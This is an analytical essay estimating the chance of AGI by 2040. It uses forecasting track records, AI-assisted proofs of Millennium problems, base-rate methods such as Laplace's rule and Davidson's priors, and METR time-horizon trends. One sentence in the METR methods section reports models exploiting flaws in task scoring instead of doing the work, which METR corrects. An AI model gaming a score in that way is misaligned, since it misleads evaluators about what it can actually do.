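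Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a different group, 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey about 2025. Most were early in their careers and expected AI to advance fast. Half thought HLMI would exist by 2030, and 90% by 2040. The table combines results from both reviews.

| Quantity | Who forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
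| FrontierMath | AI Digest respondents | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming) | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | AI Digest respondents | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | AI Digest respondents | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
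| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, annualised | Superforecasters | $90bn by end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | AI Digest respondents | $16bn by end of 2025 | $30.4bn |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | AI Digest respondents | 2% by end of 2025 | About 0.6% |

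Todd's FrontierMath forecast was above average for the panel, and he had not expected a score of 97% until 2030. He attributes his misses to two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend held. He also misjudged how steady progress shows up in benchmark scores. When the underlying trend is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects two more will soon guess too low. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

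The AI Digest respondents largely avoided these errors on benchmarks, but they too underestimated revenue by nearly half. Epoch AI checked whether a confusing question explained this. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even starting from the correct figure, the growth of two to three times a year that many respondents assumed would have given at most $19.2 billion, whereas revenue actually grew about 4.8 times.

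Similar misses go back several years. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, AI experts surveyed in 2022 expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in 2030. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and several systems got perfect scores a year later, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* complained that ChatGPT had met, within months, several milestones that researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey had put five years away.

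But forecasters have not always erred in this direction. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 check of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that the site's users expected progress to be too fast. Correcting for that bias in 2021 would have made forecasts for the next five years worse.

### The mathematics of 2026

The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them less than two years after the survey. A constant annual chance that reaches 50% by 2054 implies only about a 4% or 5% chance of a solution that soon. Todd had estimated a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

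Outsiders have checked some of the claims much more thoroughly than others. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, but people still have to make sure that the theorem it proves is the one they care about.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had matched its theorem to the standard statement, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof. Alpöge also claims a more general result, which the certificate does not cover. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports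 that Alpöge pointed Anthropic's Claude model towards a promising approach and that Claude then went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. No human fully understands the proof yet, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million Millennium Prize for it.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, is less settled. On 8 September, OpenAI published a paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Another group announced its own AI-assisted Navier–Stokes result on 20 November, but nobody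 outside that group had checked it when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared.

OpenAI has also announced a solution to half of another Millennium problem. One of its models proved that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four known forces, is logically sound. Five physicists chosen by OpenAI accepted the result on 10 November, after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page written proof when Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* (2026) reported the verdict. The other half, the mass gap, remains unsolved, and the physicist Edward Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

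Even if the Navier–Stokes proof fails, the Riemann certificate alone makes the 2054 median look far too late, unless one insists that AI must work without a human guide. It also weakens an argument that many people with long timelines have relied on. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small. It is less clear how far this carries over to other work, because a computer can check a proof, which gives an AI system a reliable signal to learn from, and few jobs offer such a signal. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, no AI that summer could yet turn a one-paragraph request into an original text adventure with ten hours of play as good as a classic of the genre.

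### How AI 2027 has fared

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Because the story includes many numerical predictions, the group can compare actual AI progress with the predicted pace. If the story has AI reaching a benchmark score in twelve months and it actually takes sixteen, progress on that benchmark ran at 75% of the predicted pace.

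The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that overall progress in early 2026 was at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* had predicted. By August the group had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026). The result depends on the averaging method. In the first grading, weighting all fifteen predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the group preferred to average across categories.

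The group overestimated some things and underestimated others. It forecast a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. It expected the leading company to be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, by Todd's figures. It wrongly predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and it considers its forecast of public concern about AI its biggest numerical mistake. AI also sped up AI research less than forecast, which the group now attributes partly to having overestimated the speedup at the start.

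The same people wrote the scenario, chose the measures and graded the results, so a check by someone else is useful. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that nearly everything predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and called progress "roughly one month behind". A reader pointed out that the scenario was only about four months old in August, so a one-month delay amounted to 20 to 25%.

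Slower progress does little by itself to push the scenario's end past 2040. The scenario covers 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027, and the end of 2040 is about 189 months after April 2025. Progress would have to average roughly a sixth of the predicted pace for the scenario to finish after 2040. Anyone who expects no AGI by then has to think that the later chapters are wrong, and the grades so far provide little evidence about those. They cover a period in which AI companies mostly did more of what they were already doing. The final chapters depend on AI greatly accelerating its own development, and on that measure actual progress has lagged behind the scenario.

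### Which record bears on AGI

AI benchmark scores and revenue have exceeded most forecasts, but AI's effects on the wider economy have not. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. The same two years could therefore suggest that experts underestimate AI or that they judge it well, depending on which forecasts are checked.

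AGI, as used here, depends on what AI can do, so benchmarks measure something closer to it than GDP does. Small economic effects are weak evidence against AGI by 2040, since AI could be capable of nearly all mental work for some years before firms reorganised around it. They are much stronger evidence against an event such as Erdil's, which requires AI to be in use. But benchmarks consist mainly of tidy tasks with answers a computer can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI's abilities on real research work are growing far more slowly than benchmark trends suggest.

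In Epoch AI's review, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. People can agree on next year's scores but disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about how much progress toward AGI the scores represent. Accurate benchmark forecasts are therefore little reason to trust someone's date for AGI.

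Revenue falls between the two kinds of measure, since customers pay for work they find useful, even if no benchmark tests it. It is still far below the level AGI would imply. OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $100 billion in July 2026, which is half a percent of the $20 trillion that Erdil uses as his marker for automating remote work. At 2025's growth rate of 4.8 times a year, revenue would reach $20 trillion in under three and a half years, and at 50% a year it would take about thirteen. Both dates fall before the end of 2040, but they assume that growth continues for years at a scale no company has reached, and nothing in the forecasting record since 2025 tests that assumption.

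### How far to move a panel's median

One way to use the record is to compare how long things took with how long forecasters expected. In 2022, experts thought an olympiad gold medal was eight years away, and it took three, or three eighths of the expected wait. The same kind of adjustment can be applied to the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI forecast. If AGI takes half as long as the panel expects, the panel's probability for 2054, 28 years after 2026, becomes the probability for 2040, 14 years after. The panel's answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and a straight line between them gives 45% by 2054.

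| Share of the expected wait that AGI actually takes | Panel's median year, if AGI comes this century | Chance of no AGI by end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2050 | 78% |
| Three quarters | 2044 | 70% |
| Half | 2038 | 55% |
| Three eighths, as for the olympiad gold | 2035 | 42% |

These figures are rough because the panel's medians are rough, but they show how much a correction matters. With the largest correction, the weak version of "no AGI by 2040" is still defensible, and the middle version has slightly less than an even chance of being true. Even with no correction, the strong version doesn't follow from the panel's answers.

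There are two reasons not to use the last row. The panel answered in April and May 2026, after its members had seen the surprises of 2025. Some had presumably adjusted their forecasts, as Todd had, so correcting them again would count the same surprises twice. The misses are also less independent than they look. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's horizon all moved faster than expected largely because the acceleration of 2024 continued, so those misses are closer to one mistake than to three.

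Todd also reviewed only eighteen months, and the fourteen years to 2040 are more than nine times as long. Over that time the trend has to continue despite limits on money, chips and electricity that have hardly affected it so far. Forecasters who extrapolated the rapid early progress of driverless cars had several years of good data too, and their predictions were too optimistic.

However, making no correction is hard to justify. The mathematics results came after the panel had answered, and they went against an expectation about originality that many panel members probably shared. Assuming that AGI will take between half and three quarters as long to arrive as the panel expected allows for both considerations. This puts the median between 2038 and 2044, and the chance of no AGI by the end of 2040 between 55% and 70%.

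## Starting from base rates

The forecasts discussed so far come from people who know current AI well, and their answers mix that knowledge with a general sense of how long big projects take. A forecaster can separate the two by first ignoring today's systems and asking how often people succeed at anything this ambitious, which is called a base rate. This is hard to calculate for AGI because nobody has ever built one. Historians usually date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth, which gives 70 years of trying without success through the end of 2026. Dividing successes by years of trying gives an annual chance of zero, but the same method would have given every invention a zero chance the year before it arrived.

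### Laplace's rule and a more cautious version

Pierre-Simon Laplace, an 18th-century French mathematician, met this difficulty when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before the first trial all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. For AGI, let each year be a trial. The chance of m failures in a row is (1 − p)^m for a known p, and averaging over all possible values of p gives

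∫₀¹ (1 − p)^m dp = 1/(m + 1)

By the same reasoning, the chance of m + n failures in a row is 1/(m + n + 1). Dividing this by the first result gives the chance that the next n years fail, given that m years already have:

(m + 1) / (m + 1 + n)

After 70 years without AGI, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 71/85 chance, or about 84%, of no AGI in the 14 years through the end of 2040.

The trouble with the rule shows up at the start. With no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. Nobody should have thought in 1956 that AGI was that close, and an estimate that begins far too high is still too high after 70 years of correction. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, proposed a repair. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance and calls it 1/N. Low values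 of p then get more weight at the start, in proportion to (1 − p)^(N − 2), and the same averaging gives

(N − 1 + m) / (N − 1 + m + n)

Setting N = 2 gives Laplace's rule. A larger N has the same effect as assuming N − 2 failed attempts before the research began.

| First-year chance | Chance of AGI in 2027 | No AGI by end of 2040 | Year by which AGI has an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 84% | 2097 |
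| 1/100 | 0.6% | 92% | 2195 |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 96% | 2395 |
| 1/1000 | 0.1% | 99% | 3095 |

The formula also determines how quickly failed years should lower the estimated annual chance of AGI. Starting from 1/100, 50 failed years lower it to 1/150. Davidson also tried a version that updates faster, which lowers it to 1/600, and one that updates more slowly, which lowers it only to 1/105. He found both unreasonable. When the first-year chance is low, the choice of version makes little difference.

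The 70 failures also add little to a sceptic's case. At N = 1000, they lower the annual chance of AGI only from 1/1000 to 1/1070. Anyone who reaches 99% confidence in "no AGI by 2040" with this method gets nearly all of that confidence from believing, before any AI research had happened, that AGI would take many centuries.

### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

Davidson prefers a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He chose this range by looking at reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the thing being forecast.

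He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was deliberately trying to build. He listed 11 that succeeded, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failed projects, he lowered his estimate to a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to N = 300. Someone less worried about the missing failures might assume a 50% chance within 50 years and start at 1/50.

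His second class was technologies that transformed work and society. Economists call technologies that change nearly every industry, such as steam power and electricity, general-purpose technologies, but Davidson wanted developments as large as AGI might be, and assumed that history contains two. He then spread the chance of another across the years in proportion to the technological progress made in each, which caps the first-year chance at about 1/130. If steam, electricity and the computer all qualify, there are three cases in about 250 years, and the cap is nearer 1/80. Davidson says there may be no real precedent.

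He found a similar upper limit by considering technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020. If ten of them would be transformative, and it is hard to believe that even one will arrive within a decade, then none can have a first-year chance much above 1/100.

The last class has the best data, but he considers it the least relevant. AI Impacts found that a famous unsolved conjecture in mathematics has roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. The Riemann hypothesis lasted 167 years, very close to the average wait that rate implies, but the rate comes from a history in which only people were trying. A base rate is reliable only if the future resembles the cases behind it, and because of AI, that is no longer true for this class.

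People have criticised the method from both sides. Commenting on the forum version of the report, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere defended Laplace's rule. He pointed out that the Dartmouth organisers really were as optimistic as the rule implies, since they hoped for a significant advance from ten people in one summer. He also suspected Davidson of counting the same evidence twice, because people know that AGI is highly ambitious partly from watching researchers fail. Davidson replied that AGI would have looked ambitious in 1956 too, since it would automate nearly all labour, but he conceded that hindsight might have made his range too conservative.

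He also argued against Laplace's rule by considering someone who starts with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible and gives the other 80% to the rule. The rule makes early success so probable that 64 years of failure nearly discredit it, and the probability that AGI is impossible rises above 90%. The chance of AGI by 2036 ends up below 2%, lower than if the person had started with a modest first-year chance of 1/100.

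Another complaint is that the result depends on the unit of time. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, Laplace's rule gives a 99% chance of AGI in the first ten years rather than 91%. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction for this kind of problem, and Davidson responds to it by choosing the unit and the chance of success on the first trial together. The unit hardly matters by now, since counting in months still gives about an 83% chance of no AGI by 2040. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's guide to the framework, called the whole approach useless because AI research has no clear "first trial".

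The starting date matters more, at least for Laplace's rule. Davidson also considered starting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable. Only 26 years have passed without AGI since then, so Laplace's rule gives a 66% chance of no AGI by 2040. With N = 300, the estimate stays at 96% because it depends so little on the number of years without AGI.

### Counting effort instead of years

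The biggest weakness of the calculation so far is that it treats every calendar year as an equal trial, even though AI research in 1965 involved a few researchers with computers far weaker than a modern phone and now involves an industry. Davidson dealt with this by counting trials in units of effort.

When he measures by research work instead of calendar years, one trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have ever done. He set the chance per trial so that a typical field, growing at 4.3% a year (the average for American research from 1930 to 2014), would give the same answer as calendar years. AI has grown faster, by about 11% a year if the number of published papers is a fair guide, so each year of AI research contains about two and a half typical years of trials (ln 1.11 / ln 1.043 ≈ 2.5). The 70 past years therefore count as 174, and the 14 future years count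 as 35. With N = 300, the chance of no AGI by 2040 is 473/508, or 93%.

The probability falls only slightly from 96% because faster growth adds past failures as well as future chances of success. If researchers did 174 typical years of work in 70 years and still failed, AGI is probably harder than they thought.

For compute, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop a single system. Davidson had to guess how compute compares with research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, while total research roughly doubled. One doubling of research was therefore worth between five and six doublings of compute. Using five, each tenfold increase in compute is worth about eleven typical years. By his figures, the largest system's compute grew tenfold nearly 18 times between 1956 and GPT-3 in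 2020.

To extend this to 2040, suppose that the largest training run has grown another 3,000-fold since GPT-3, and will grow a further 10,000-fold or millionfold by 2040. The two future figures are placeholders, and a later section covers how much growth developers can afford.

| How trials are counted | N = 100 | N = 300 | N = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 92% | 96% | 99% |
| Researchers, growing 11% a year | 89% | 93% | 97% |
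| Researchers, growing 21% a year | 87% | 91% | 95% |
| Compute, 10,000-fold growth by 2040 | 88% | 92% | 97% |
| Compute, millionfold growth by 2040 | 83% | 89% | 95% |

Each figure is the chance of no AGI by the end of 2040. Davidson also tried a more generous assumption. Under it, AGI becomes possible only once a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in two weeks (about 10^21 operations), and has a 50% chance of arriving by the time a run uses as much as all the nervous systems in the history of evolution (about 10^41). The failures before GPT-3 then count for almost nothing, and the same two growth assumptions give 87% and 81%.

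His own published central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, starting from the end of 2020, were 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting researchers and 15% counting compute. He combined them, with some weight on AGI being impossible, into 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%, and gave 20% for AGI by 2100. Because AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the 8% falls to 4.6%. That is about 0.4% a year, and at the same pace the chance of AGI between 2027 and 2040 is about 6%. His definition requires AI to match people at virtually any mental task for no more than a person would cost. This is slightly harder to meet than the definition used here, though he says his judgements are too coarse to reflect the difference.

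Another objection is that AGI probably requires several separate advances, so one lucky year would not be enough. Davidson modelled this by requiring up to 100 independent achievements while keeping the chance of AGI in the first century at 25%. With calendar years as trials, the chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 6.9%, because early failures are expected when several achievements are needed and are therefore weaker evidence against AGI. But this version makes no assumption about how many achievements remain. If three independent ones had each resisted 64 years of effort, even Laplace's rule, applied to each, would give a 0.8% chance by 2036, compared with 20% if AGI were treated as a single achievement. A sceptic who can name three such achievements has a much better argument than one who only points to the failures since 1956.

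### Economic growth and sudden jumps

Economic history offers an indirect base rate. In many economic models, machines that can replace human labour make the whole economy grow faster, so a reason to doubt faster growth is also a reason to doubt AGI. American income per person has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Over thousands of years, however, growth in world output has sped up enormously, and models fitted to that longer record, such as David Roodman's from 2020, predict another large acceleration this century. The base rate therefore depends on whether the forecaster uses 150 years of American data or several millennia of world data. Neither record helps much in dating AGI as a capability, because growth, like interest rates, might not respond until years after AGI arrives.

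AI Impacts has studied whether technologies improve in sudden jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the group examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each added more than a century of progress at the earlier pace. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) counts another 53 jumps that were smaller or less certain. The largest jump was the atomic bomb, which the group's *The Biggest Technological Leaps* puts at about 6,000 years of progress in explosives.

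If the 37 trends covered 200 years each on average, which is only a guess, ten jumps in 7,400 years of trends would make the chance of a jump in any given trend about 2% over 14 years. This estimate is probably too high, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* describes how the group offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. The chance also depends on the measure. A measure that nobody was trying to improve can leap when a new technology arrives, while one that many people are working on tends to rise slowly, because they have already made the easy gains.

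AI companies work hard on the things that AI benchmarks measure, so smooth progress is the better guess. But software needs no new factories, and one good idea can spread within weeks. The rarity of jumps is a decent reason to doubt that AGI will appear in 2027 from systems with obvious gaps. It is a much weaker reason to doubt AGI by 2040, since 14 years of fast but smooth progress might be enough.

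### How much evidence it takes to overturn a base rate

Base rates provide the best argument for the strong version of "no AGI by 2040". Nearly every entry in the N = 300 column is above 90%, and Davidson's central estimate is about 94%. But he deliberately left out everything known about actual AI systems, and the strong version can't be defended once much of that evidence is included.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction. The 6% chance of AGI by 2040 is the same as odds of 6 to 94. We multiply these odds by the Bayes factor, which is how likely the evidence would be if AGI is coming by 2040, divided by how likely it would be if not. We can take as evidence that by late 2026 AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and earns its developers over $100 billion a year. If there was a 50% chance of seeing this by now if AGI arrives by 2040, and a 5% chance if it doesn't, then the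 Bayes factor is 10, the odds become 60 to 94, and the chance of no AGI by 2040 drops from 94% to 61%.

Multiplying the odds of AGI by 2040 by only 1.7 would have brought the chance of no AGI below 90% and refuted the strong version. Lowering that chance to 50% takes a factor of about 16, and lowering it below 10%, which would also refute the weak version, takes about 140.

People will disagree about the 5%. Someone who thinks AI can easily become brilliant at mathematics decades before it can run a company might say 25%, which makes the factor 2 and leaves an 89% chance of no AGI. In 2021 Davidson listed running a company, writing a novel and conducting scientific research among the things AI was nowhere near doing. AI has since narrowed the gap most in research, so a sceptic now has to explain why it will be unable to do the others for another 14 years.

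Results that share a cause are not separate pieces of evidence, as with the benchmark misses in the previous section. Three benchmark results that each justify a factor of 3 would together justify a factor of 27 if they were independent, but barely more than 3 if the same growth in compute caused them all. The table above already includes some of that growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had presumably considered both the base rate and most of this evidence when it gave answers that implied a 78% chance of no AGI by 2040, so averaging its figure with Davidson's would count the base rate twice.

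## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can do

Base rates leave out what AI systems can do now, and forecasters usually account for that by extending a trend, most often the trend in METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a stated chance of success, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled every few months for years, and if this continues, then long before 2040 AI will handle tasks that take a person a full year.

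### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR then pays skilled people to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the AI will get. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who were checking that the task worked.

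Next, METR gives the model a set of tools and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and correct those scores. METR then fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success, P, to the logarithm of the task's length, t. One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which P equals 0.8, which works out as h divided by 4^(1/β). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours should then have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours, which is close to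 what METR found for Anthropic's Mythos.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

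### The trend, and the limits of the task suite

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists most of the series. METR added Mythos in May, and the last row comes from press coverage of METR's November update.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
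| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

The doubling time depends on the period. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of the original paper, gives about seven months over the previous six years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days since 2024. The table shows a similar speedup, from a doubling about every six months between GPT-4 and o1 to one about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6. Four months is a reasonable round figure for the recent doubling time.

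The newest numbers are the least certain. To find the point where a model's success falls to half, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it has been running out of them. Its January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May that no measurement above 16 hours was reliable.

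Two outside analysts have reworked METR's data. One of them, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings, which METR treats as exact. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. It remains untested whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true trend would be steeper than the estimate.

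The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of that easy range lies between the horizons of GPT-4 and o1. Horizons have doubled faster since o1, even though difficulty now rises more steeply with task length, so Fithian's correction makes the recent acceleration look more impressive.

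### What METR changed in November 2026

On 20 November METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update differs from earlier releases by adding tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as open-ended tasks that call for judgement.

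The trend continued on longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, second-hand from the news site The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times behind these figures are presumably estimates, as they already were for long tasks in January.

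AI models did badly on the judgement tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. METR's staff design evaluations professionally, so they are unusually good and unusually demanding judges of this work. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. A model that never succeeds at a kind of task has no measurable time horizon for it, so the rising trend on software tasks can't be used to predict when models will start to succeed.

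### From a trend to a date

Each doubling multiplies the horizon by two, so the number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the target and the present horizon:

time left = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

A common target is a work-year of 2,000 hours. Reaching it from 16 hours requires a 125-fold increase, or about 7 doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes 28 months, which gives April 2029 when counted from the end of 2026. Starting from a 40-hour week and using the newer doubling time of 3.6 months, it takes about 20 months, which gives late summer 2028.

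The end of 2040 is 168 months after the end of 2026. For seven doublings to take that long, they would have to average 24 months each. That is six times the recent doubling time and more than three times the average from 2019 to 2025.

Errors in the present horizon barely affect this calculation. If 16 hours is too high by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, AI reaches work-year tasks five months later. A tenfold error adds about 13 months at the current pace, which is why METR could say in its original paper that an error of that size would not change its conclusion. An error in the doubling time matters far more, because it affects every remaining doubling.

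The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, gives a second trend line. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five ECI points. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, which implies that the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. At that rate, seven more doublings, or 35 points, would take two and a half years. For them to take until the end of 2040, the best score would have to rise by only 2.5 points a year.

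The two lines agree partly because the conversion uses METR's data. ECI does cover more than software, though, and the biggest jump looks less dramatic on it. Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos's time horizon alarmed people, while its ECI score stayed close to trend. The AI Futures Project and others expect the line to steepen, partly because of evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier.

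### Naam's critique

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that these calculations use the wrong starting point and the wrong growth rate. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real research tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Converting ECI scores into METR horizons gives roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times longer.

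OpenAI's posts on its data mostly support him, though the data measure something different from METR's suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, used an AI classifier to group researchers' requests by how long a person would need and to judge whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out unclear cases. More than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A November post under the same main title counts tasks that agents completed on their own. OpenAI estimates that between March and October the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

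Naam's figure of 16 minutes is higher than OpenAI's own number because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. These adjustments favour AI, so they can't explain why his figure is so low. In a rough check, a curve of METR's type drawn through OpenAI's two October results, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint, gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes and a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. The exact match is partly luck, because the check leaves out Naam's adjustments and extends the curve far below the two-hour tasks.

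Some of the gap with METR's numbers arises because METR times people who have never seen the project before, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code and would finish the same work much faster. Naam says the difference could be as much as tenfold. A full tenfold correction would leave gaps of about 3.3 and 4.1 times, or roughly two doublings (eight months). The rest could come from OpenAI's work being messier and from OpenAI not counting successes that needed help.

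Naam's claim about speed is more damaging to short timelines. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend predicts. OpenAI's March and October figures allow a rough estimate of the rate, using the same curve for both months:

| OpenAI's own research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
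| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. In March, doubling the length of a task halved the odds that an agent would succeed. By October, it cut them by only about a third. Agents got much better at long tasks but kept failing some short ones.

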